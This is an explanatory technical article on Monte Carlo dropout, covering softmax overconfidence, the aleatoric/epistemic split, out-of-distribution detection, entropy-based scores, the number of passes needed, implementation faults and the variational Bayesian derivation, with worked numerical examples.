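# Monte Carlo dropout: uncertainty estimates, internal representations and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

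## Dropout, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Monte Carlo dropout is a method for estimating how far to trust a neural network's prediction. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and use the disagreement between the runs as a measure of uncertainty. This measure helps people decide when not to rely on the network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), which gave the method its name, describes a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the doubtful ones to a person.

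### A small image classifier

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) trained several networks on it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. One had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers (layers between the input and output) of 800 units each, and ten outputs, one per digit.

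Each unit produces a single number, its activation. It multiplies every number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$. A popular choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For unit $i$ in layer $l+1$:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}^{(l+1)}\, h_j^{(l)} + b_i^{(l+1)}\Big)$$

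Training adjusts the weights, about 1.3 million of them in this network, until the outputs agree with the labels.

The 800 activations of the second hidden layer form a vector called the image's embedding. The output layer receives only this vector, so training must arrange the embeddings to let a weighted sum distinguish a 4 from a 9. Any layer's activations can serve as an embedding, but the word usually refers to those of the last layer before the classifier.

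The output layer produces ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{probability of class } c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "4" scores 5, "9" scores 2 and the other digits score 0, "4" gets a probability of about 0.91. The ten probabilities add up to one, whatever the picture shows.

### Dropout as a training method

A network with over a million weights can more or less memorise 60,000 training images and then do badly on new ones. Hinton and colleagues partly attributed this to co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with a few specific others. To reduce co-adaptation, they left out each hidden unit with probability 0.5 for each training image, so that no unit could depend on another to correct its errors.

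Write $p$ for the drop rate, the probability that a unit is set to zero, and $k = 1 - p$ for the probability that it survives. The random pattern of kept and dropped units is the mask. The 1,600 hidden units of the digit classifier allow $2^{1600}$ masks, and each picks out a thinner network that shares its weights with all the rest. In the form now in general use, one pass goes like this: draw $r_j = 1$ with probability $k$ and $r_j = 0$ otherwise, for every unit separately, then replace the activation $h_j$ with

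$$\tilde h_j = \frac{r_j\, h_j}{k}$$

and hand the result to the next layer. Dividing by $k$ keeps the average right. With $p = 0.2$, an activation of 2.0 turns into 0 one time in five and into 2.5 the other four times, which averages to 2.0. At prediction time there is no mask and no division, and the same image always gives the same answer. PyTorch's *Dropout*, the documentation page of a widely used software library, describes exactly this behaviour.

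Hinton and colleagues originally left surviving activations unscaled during training and halved the outgoing weights afterwards. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) note in *Dropout*, the fuller account of the technique, that the two versions are equivalent given suitable learning rates and starting weights. The meaning of $p$ varies between sources. Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit, and PyTorch uses it for the probability of dropping one. Gal and Ghahramani use it for the probability of keeping a unit in their formulas, but the "dropout probabilities" of 0.1 and 0.2 in their experiments are drop rates.

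Dropout reduced test errors, as its inventors had hoped. The best published result for a standard network on MNIST, without extra tricks, had been 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues got this down to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. They also limited the size of the weights, so dropout can't be credited with the whole improvement. Srivastava and colleagues provided cleaner evidence by training the same six architectures with and without dropout, which produced two clearly separate groups of test errors. By then, dropout had already been part of the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition. According to Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, that competition revived research on deep networks.

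All of this treats dropout as a regulariser, a way to reduce overfitting. Srivastava and colleagues had already tried leaving the masks on at prediction time and averaging the results. They needed about 50 random masks per image to match the accuracy of one ordinary pass, so the method is inefficient for anyone who only wants accuracy. In a paper first circulated in 2015, Gal and Ghahramani looked at the spread of those runs as well as their average, and argued that dropout training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs no change to the trained network, which surely helped make it popular.

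### Why a high probability is not a sign of familiarity

Softmax divides a total of one among the known classes, based only on the gaps between their scores. People read the resulting numbers as confidence, but the formula doesn't take into account how close the input is to the training data. This is a reason to look for another measure of uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem. As a numerical version, suppose the input is a single number $x$, all the training data lie between −1 and 1, and the network has learnt to score class A above class B by $2x$. Softmax gives class A a probability of 0.88 at $x = 1$, the edge of the data, and 0.99995 at $x = 5$. The probability rises because the difference in scores keeps growing linearly, even though there are no training examples beyond $x = 1$.

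Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that deep ReLU networks behave in the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input $x$ multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually stays in one of them. The score of class $c$ is then $\alpha\,(v_c \cdot x) + a_c$ for some fixed $v_c$ and $a_c$, so the leading class's lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, and its probability approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes share the same $v_c$ in a region, and it covers almost every direction.

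Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but show that a network can still be highly confident about unfamiliar images whose pixel values are legal. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, and fed it random noise, scaled up until the network's top probability reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the legal range, 99.9% of these noise images still got a top probability above 95%.

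The problem is less severe on ordinary photographs. The same network's top softmax probability averaged 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Softmax confidence therefore carries some information about familiarity. But 0.800 is far too high for images that belong to none of the classes, and someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the input was unfamiliar.

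Some classifiers have safeguards against this that the standard ReLU classifier lacks. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. A follow-up, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra output class to a neural network and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the data.

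### Two kinds of uncertainty

A digit classifier may be uncertain whether an image shows a 4 or a 9 because the writer drew a digit halfway between the two, or because its training data included too few examples of a particular style of 4. More training images would resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of each. Even a perfect model of a coin toss would offer only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. The probabilities are fifty-fifty in both cases, so a single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

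The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one holds fixed. Two classes that overlap when described by one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, and uncertainty that looked aleatoric disappears. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) compares the dispute to the old one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, since the answer depends on what counts as knowledge. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning practice usually means only uncertainty about the network's parameters after training. This leaves out doubt about whether the chosen type of model is suitable, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman include. Dropout masks vary the weights inside one fixed architecture, so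 it's hard to see how they could reflect that doubt.

### Familiar inputs, near misses and distant ones

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or class than the training data, and an in-distribution input comes from the same source and classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, define one distribution as out-of-distribution relative to another if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the other has practically none. For example, a photograph of a car is out-of-distribution for a classifier of animals. They don't count a blurry photograph of a dog as out-of-distribution, because "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should give it.

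The car example also shows that unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty are different, though people often conflate them. Training on more animal photographs might help the classifier recognize dogs, but it would never add the label "car". Ideally, the classifier would still be very uncertain about the car, but experiments are needed to show whether a given score reflects this.

Some unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect than others. Near out-of-distribution inputs closely resemble the training data, while far ones do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues classify photographs of other objects in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, such as apples and bottles, as near. They classify handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near sets as those that change only the class of object and far sets as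 those that also change the style of image. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still sorts the datasets in much the same way.

This sorting by content doesn't work for ImageNet because its thousand classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues instead group datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them. That is a reasonable way to build a graded test, but it makes the result that detectors struggle with near inputs partly true by construction. The same result on CIFAR-10 is an empirical finding because the datasets there are grouped by content.

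### How researchers score the methods

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three unfamiliar images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. In the house-number experiment of Hein and colleagues, low softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can be calculated without a threshold. Using a detector in practice requires a threshold, which has to be chosen by other means.

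Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an ImageNet classifier that predicted "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and "stone wall" with 88% confidence, and was wrong both times. Two mistakes can't establish whether the classifier is well calibrated, since even a well-calibrated classifier is wrong on about one in six predictions made with 83% confidence. Expected calibration error therefore groups many predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 60 predictions made at 0.9 confidence are right 80% of the time, and 40 made at 0.6 are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

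Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the test set, and higher is better. A probability of 0.9 on the right digit contributes −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.61, so one confident error can offset dozens of good predictions. When the model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, a probability density replaces the probability. Gal and Ghahramani report this measure because it depends on the predicted uncertainty as well as the prediction.

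A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. In particular, good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues list dropout uncertainty among the techniques that help with calibration on familiar data but do not help detect unfamiliar inputs. They took this conclusion from an earlier study of disease detection and did not test dropout themselves.

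Whether that verdict is fair depends on three questions. The first is whether the spread between passes measures uncertainty about the weights, noise in the data, or mostly the chosen dropout rate. The second is how the random masks change the activations and embeddings before the output. The third is whether those internal representations, with or without masks, can be used to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data.

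## Computing an uncertainty score from repeated passes

The Monte Carlo dropout procedure of Gal and Ghahramani has five steps:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. At prediction time, leave dropout active at the same drop rate.
3. Run the input through the network $T$ times, with fresh masks in every dropout layer on every pass.
4. Average the $T$ outputs to get the prediction.
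5. Measure how much the $T$ outputs differ from one another.

"Monte Carlo" methods estimate a quantity by random sampling. In *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, Pim and Pryer (2026) explain that, with the weights and the input fixed, each stochastic pass is an independent draw from a single distribution of outputs. Calculating that distribution's exact mean and spread would require running every possible mask, all $2^{1600}$ of them for the digit classifier, so people estimate them from a sample of passes. More passes bring the estimate closer to the spread that the masks produce, but they can't make that spread a better measure of uncertainty.

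### Predicting a quantity

When the network predicts a number, such as a temperature, write $f_t$ for the output of pass $t$. The prediction is the average, and the predictive variance is the sample variance plus a noise term:

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t - \bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}$$

Suppose five passes predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The average is 20 and the sample variance is 2.5. If the noise term is 1.5, the predictive variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 degrees. Gal and Ghahramani divide by $T$ rather than $T-1$, which would give 2.0 instead of 2.5 here but makes little difference at 100 passes.

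The noise term represents scatter in the measurements themselves, which would remain even if every pass agreed. Gal and Ghahramani derive its size from their Bayesian interpretation of dropout training. Because the term is the same for every input, it doesn't affect which inputs look most uncertain, but leaving it out makes error bars too narrow.

Some researchers build error bars directly from the passes. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) runs 50 passes per time step and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the outputs as the ends of a 95% interval. With 50 passes, only about one output lies beyond each end, so one or two unusual masks can shift the interval noticeably. This kind of interval also has no term for noise in the data. It covers only the spread of the network's outputs, which may be much narrower than the range of likely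 values for the next observation.

### Predicting a class

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities on each pass, so there are more ways to measure the spread. The usual scores rely on entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. Write $\pi_{t,c}$ for the probability of class $c$ on pass $t$, and $\bar\pi_c$ for its average over the passes. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats, the three scores are:

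$$\text{predictive entropy} = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c \ln \bar\pi_c$$

$$\text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_c \pi_{t,c}\ln \pi_{t,c}\Big)$$

$$\text{mutual information} = \text{predictive entropy} - \text{expected entropy}$$

Predictive entropy averages the passes and then takes the entropy. Expected entropy takes the entropy of each pass and then averages. The gap between them is zero if all the passes give the same probabilities, and it grows as they disagree. Here are three cases with two classes and four passes:

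| Probability of class one on each pass | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

A digit drawn halfway between a 4 and a 9 could produce the first row, where every thinned network outputs 0.5. In the second row, each thinned network is confident, but their predictions conflict. Predictive entropy is high in both rows, so it can't distinguish them. Expected entropy is high only in the first row, and mutual information is high only in the second. All three scores are low in the last row, and they would be just as low for a nonsense image if every pass happened to give it the same confident label.

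Researchers commonly call expected entropy the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and mutual information the epistemic part. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) use these names in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, for a network that reads brain scans, outlines a tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features. Expected entropy made up most of the total uncertainty for the grade and the genetic features, while mutual information made up most of it for the outline. The arithmetic guarantees only that the two parts add up to the total. The names are accurate only if the variation that the masks introduce in the weights matches the actual uncertainty about them.

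A simpler score is the variance of the class probabilities across passes. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. This explains why the two scores tend to behave alike. In the second row of the table, the variance is 0.2025 for each class, which sums to 0.405, reasonably close to the mutual information of 0.495.

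The variance between passes is easily confused with the variance of the predicted label, $\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)$. For two classes, the label variance depends only on the average probability and peaks when that average is 0.5, whether or not the passes agree. It is 0.25 in both of the first two rows, although the variance between passes is zero in the first. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) rejects variance because it depends only on the average probability, but this objection doesn't apply to the variance between passes.

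### Ambiguous digits, nonsense and attacks

Smith and Gal tested whether real networks match the table by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Blending the pixels gives a double exposure, which looks like nothing in the training set. The second method used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Averaging the compressed codes of two digits gives an image that still looks handwritten but could pass for either digit. Across 3,000 halfway blends, predictive entropy was high for both kinds. Mutual information was clearly higher for the double exposures than for the ambiguous digits, as expected if it detects unfamiliar images rather than difficult ones.

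In the same paper, Smith and Gal also found examples of the third row. They compressed each MNIST image to two numbers, which let them draw a map of the possible images and colour it by uncertainty. Mutual information was low near the training digits, but also in some regions far from them, where the rebuilt images were meaningless. The network confidently classified one such image as a 2. Pooling the passes of several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, raised mutual information in some of these regions. This suggests that changing the mask within a single network doesn't always vary its predictions enough where uncertainty should be high.

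Their last experiment was on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. They retrained the end of an image network to tell cats from dogs, used 20 passes per picture, and tried three attacks at two strengths. Mutual information separated the attacked pictures from ordinary and noisy ones with an AUROC between 0.53, which is barely better than chance, and 0.73. Predictive entropy scored between 0.05 and 0.48, always worse than chance, because the attacks had pushed the network towards wrong answers that looked more certain than its predictions on normal pictures. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough will drive both scores to zero.

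The best score depends on its purpose. A score for finding predictions that are likely to be wrong should reflect ties between classes as well as disagreement between passes, since a guess between two equally likely classes is wrong half the time. In the brain-scan study, splitting the uncertainty into its parts did not consistently detect errors better than predictive entropy alone. The case for mutual information is stronger when the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs and the data include many ambiguous familiar ones.

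### How many passes are enough

As the number of passes $T$ grows, the average output stabilizes first. If the outputs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of their average is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many passes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard error is 0.02 at 25 passes and 0.01 at 100.

The spread is harder to pin down. Pim and Pryer give the exact variance of the sample variance, where $\mu_2$ is the true variance of the outputs and $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean:

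$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,\mu_2^2\right)$$

For a normal distribution, $\mu_4 = 3\mu_2^2$, and the expression reduces to $2\mu_2^2/(T-1)$. The relative error of the standard deviation is about half that of the variance, so it is roughly $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$. This gives 24% at 10 passes, 16% at 20, 10% at 50 and 7% at 100. *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also found that the variance converged more slowly than the mean.

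Class probabilities are often far from normally distributed across passes. Suppose one mask in fifty flips a confident prediction to another class. About two times in three, a set of twenty passes will include no such mask, and every pass will predict the same class. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that small samples miss rare predictions, and that this affects the epistemic score most. The paper is discussing ensembles of five to ten separately trained networks, but the warning applies equally to five or ten dropout passes.

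Mutual information is also too low on average when there are too few passes. If each mask gives 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chance, the true score is 0.495. Two passes agree half the time, which gives a score of zero, so the average score is 0.247. With four passes the average is about 0.38, and with twenty it is about 0.47. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, reduce this bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each pass left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias.

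Christensen and colleagues also show that the number of passes limits the possible scores. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of passes, whichever is smaller. With four passes of a ten-class network, it can reach at most $\ln 4 = 1.39$, though ten classes would allow 2.30. Another limit applies to confident predictions. Suppose nine passes give class one a probability of 1 and the tenth gives it 0.9. Expected entropy is 0.033 and mutual information is 0.023. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that no other ten passes with the same predictive entropy could have a lower expected entropy, and therefore a higher mutual information. A small epistemic share in a very confident prediction may therefore reflect the number of passes, $T$, more than the network. For the same reason, mutual information scores from 10 passes and from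 100 aren't directly comparable.

Most people use between 20 and 100 passes. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried 10 to 100 and chose 30, because the average scores on their test set levelled off at about 20 to 30. This is limited evidence that 30 passes are enough for a single patient, because averaging over 236 patients smooths out the random error in each patient's score. Individual scores can still vary from one run to the next when the average is steady. By the formula above, the standard deviation for a single patient would still be off by about 13% at 30 passes.

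*Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) compared the certainty score of each detected object at smaller numbers of passes with its score at 100 passes. The differences were largest below 10 passes, fell gradually until 40, and then stayed roughly constant. The study used 100 passes as the reference because that was the most the hardware could handle, so the reference score also has sampling error. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which estimates the relative position of sensors, found that most of the improvement in its error intervals came between 5 and 25 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports no significant difference between 50, 200 and 500 passes.

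These numbers fit the theory reasonably well. Twenty or thirty passes are enough to estimate an average over a test set or to separate inputs whose scores differ by a factor of two. For an individual decision near a threshold, such as whether a doctor should look at a scan, a hundred would be safer.

### Reducing the cost

The total computation grows in proportion to $T$. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore rate the training effort of Monte Carlo dropout as minimal and its prediction effort as high. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, taking no longer than a single pass. This saves time if there is enough spare hardware, but it doesn't save energy. The simplest way to run the passes in parallel is to put $T$ copies of the input into one batch, the group of inputs that a network processes together, and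 give each copy its own mask. Memory limits how many copies fit in a batch, so *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* runs its 30 passes in groups of five.

The network can save more computation by running everything before the first dropout layer only once, because that part gives the same result on every pass. If a share $a$ of the computation comes before that layer, $T$ passes take as much computation as $a + T(1-a)$ ordinary ones. With $a = 0.95$ and $T = 30$, that is 2.45 instead of 30. Smith and Gal's cat-and-dog network would benefit even more, because its only dropout layer sits just before the final classifier. The drawback is that the early layers contribute nothing to the disagreement between passes.

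Pim and Pryer propose a different way to reduce computation. They combine many rough estimates, each from a few passes, with a smaller number of finer ones from more passes, and reuse masks between them. They report efficiency gains over the ordinary method, but it's hard to see where a gain could come from for the mean, because their estimate is a weighted average of independent passes and no set of weights is more accurate than the plain average of the same passes.

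Other methods avoid sampling altogether, and instead calculate how the mean and variance move through the network. The first step is exact. Masking leaves the mean of an activation $h_j$ unchanged and gives it a variance of $h_j^2\,p/k$. The masks are independent, so the weighted sum in the next layer has

$$\text{mean} = \sum_j w_j h_j + b, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p}{k}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2$$

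With $p = 0.2$, a single activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1 give a variance of 1. After that, the calculation needs approximations. One is to treat the sum as normally distributed, compute its mean and variance after ReLU, and pass these to the next layer. Units that share masked inputs are also correlated, and tracking every correlation would take a lot of computation.

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) tested a method of this kind on Boston Housing, a small set of house prices, against a reference of 10,000 passes. The method's standard deviation was closer to the reference than the one from 500 sampled passes, but its mean was less accurate than the one from a little over 100. It took less computation than sampling only when sampling used about 175 passes or more, so replacing 30 passes with it would have made the standard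 deviation more accurate but saved no time.

The savings can be much larger on small devices. In *The Benefit of the Doubt*, Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021) passed a normal distribution through the convolutional layers of networks that recognise activities and sounds, and sampled only at the final softmax. They report cutting inference time and energy by a factor of 8 to 28 compared with existing methods. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) reports speedups of several orders of magnitude from a similar calculation, but for networks with normally distributed weights instead of dropout masks.

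### Implementation faults

Most faults in a Monte Carlo dropout program don't cause an error message. The program still prints a plausible prediction and an uncertainty score, and the fault shows only in how the score behaves.

The easiest mistake to spot is accidentally leaving dropout off. Standard software disables dropout when the user switches a network to evaluation mode, so all $T$ passes are identical and the spread is exactly zero. Switching only some of the dropout layers back on is harder to notice, because the spread is too small but not zero. In *Using nn.Dropout2d at eval() time (for modelling uncertainty)*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, the first poster's code reactivates just one type of dropout layer. A reply suggests searching the network for every layer with "Dropout" in its type name. This would still miss dropout that the code applies as a plain function, so it's worth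 checking the list of active layers by hand.

Putting the whole network in training mode turns on dropout, but it also changes batch normalization, which rescales activations by their mean and variance. In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses stored averages from training. In training mode it uses the current batch, so the result for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The worst case is a batch of $T$ copies of a single input. In a fully connected network, at a batch normalization layer before the first dropout layer, the batch mean then equals each activation, so subtracting it makes the layer's output the same for every input. Someone in the forum thread who tried training mode saw large variation between passes and very low accuracy, which is only an anecdote but is what one would expect.

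One way to check for this fault is to turn dropout off and run an image first alone and then in a batch with others. The two outputs should match. The fix is to put every layer except dropout in evaluation mode, as *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) does for its 50 passes. Even then, the stored averages may not suit activations with dropout masks applied.

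Gal and Ghahramani draw a separate mask for every input, as standard dropout layers do, but hand-written code sometimes uses one mask for a whole batch. If the batch holds $T$ copies of one image, all the outputs are identical and the spread is zero, as it would be with dropout off. If the batch holds different images, each image's score over many passes is still valid, but the errors are no longer independent across images. The predictions for unrelated images shift together from pass to pass, so averaging over the batch removes less noise than it would with separate masks.

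Finally, someone may add dropout to a network that was trained without it. The code still runs and the passes disagree, often a lot, but the disagreement mostly reflects damage to the network, which wasn't trained to work with missing units. The averaged prediction is then usually much less accurate than a deterministic pass. Accuracy can also drop in a network that was trained with dropout. Smith and Gal saw this in their cat-and-dog network and suspected that their drop rate was too high. Checking the training code for dropout is faster than trying to infer the cause from the scores.

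## The Bayesian interpretation and the objections to it

The spread between passes comes from random masks, so it's not obvious why it should measure uncertainty about the weights. Gal and Ghahramani argued that it approximately does, because training with dropout amounts to fitting a probability distribution over the weights. Critics accept most of the algebra but dispute whether the fitted distribution resembles the one given by Bayes' rule.

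### The posterior and the predictive integral

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. A Bayesian treats the weights $w$ as unknown and starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of each training label given its input. With capital $P$ for probabilities, since $p$ is the drop rate, and $D$ for the $N$ training examples:

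$$P(w \mid D) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x_n, w)$$

The result is the posterior, which describes the weights that remain plausible after seeing the data. To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving each set of weights its posterior probability:

$$P(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int P(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, P(w \mid D)\, dw$$

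If only two settings of the weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the first gave "4" a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, the overall probability of "4" would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. For a network with over a million weights, nobody can calculate the posterior or the integral exactly.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that is easy to sample from, and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln q(w) - \ln P(w \mid D)$ over weights drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It can't be calculated directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but there is a way around this:

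$$\ln P(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln P(Y \mid X, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\big)}_{\text{lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}\big)$$

The left side, called the log evidence, is the log-probability of all the training labels $Y$ given the inputs $X$. It doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the lower bound reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The first term of the bound is higher when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data well, and the second is a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior.

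### From the lower bound to the dropout loss

Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ that matches what dropout does. For each layer, the random weight matrix is

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(r_1, r_2, \dots), \qquad r_j = 1 \text{ with probability } k, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Training adjusts the matrix $M$. Column $j$ of $W$ contains the weights from unit $j$ to the next layer, so setting the column to zero has the same effect as dropping the unit. This version of dropout doesn't divide the surviving activations by $k$.

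The fit term in the bound is an average over all masks, and there are far too many masks to evaluate. Gal and Ghahramani therefore estimate it with a single random mask per training example. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, which is enough for training in many small steps. If the quantity being predicted has normally distributed noise of variance $1/\tau$, each example adds $\frac{\tau}{2}(y_n - \hat y_n)^2$ plus a constant to the loss, where $\hat y_n$ is the masked network's output.

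For the penalty term, they use a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$ for each weight. The number $l$, the length-scale, expresses how smooth the function should be, and a large $l$ favours small weights and smooth functions. Under this prior, a column $m$ of $M$ has a penalty of $\frac{l^2}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2$ when it survives, which happens with probability $k$, and none when it is zero. Summing over the columns gives

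$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}) \approx \frac{k\,l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

Because $q$ puts all its probability on isolated points, Gal and Ghahramani first replace each point with a very narrow normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. Every column then follows a mixture of two narrow peaks, one at $m$ and one at zero. The formula holds if the peaks don't overlap. *KL condition*, an appendix to Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, justifies this by assuming very wide layers and columns that differ from one another like random normal vectors. Trained weights need not satisfy this assumption, but the formula doesn't really depend on it, because when $\sigma$ is tiny the peaks overlap only if $m$ is almost exactly zero.

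Putting the terms together, changing the sign and dividing by $\tau N$ gives a loss to minimise:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2 + \frac{k\,l^2}{2\tau N}\lVert M\rVert^2$$

This is the ordinary dropout loss for regression with weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. For classification, the softmax loss replaces the squared error and $\tau$ is 1. People who train with dropout and weight decay are therefore already maximising a variational bound. The repeated passes at prediction time estimate the predictive integral with $q$ in place of the posterior. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents the method this way.

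The result requires dropout before every layer of weights. For parameters without a mask, such as the constants $b_i$, the method uses a single best estimate with no uncertainty.

### Where the noise term comes from

Matching the two penalties gives $\lambda = kl^2/(2\tau N)$, or

$$\tau = \frac{k\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

The measurement precision $\tau$ (one over the noise variance) is the keep probability $k$ times the squared length-scale $l^2$, divided by the product of twice the number of training examples $N$ and the weight decay $\lambda$. With $k = 0.8$, $l = 1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, $\tau$ is 4, so the noise has a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

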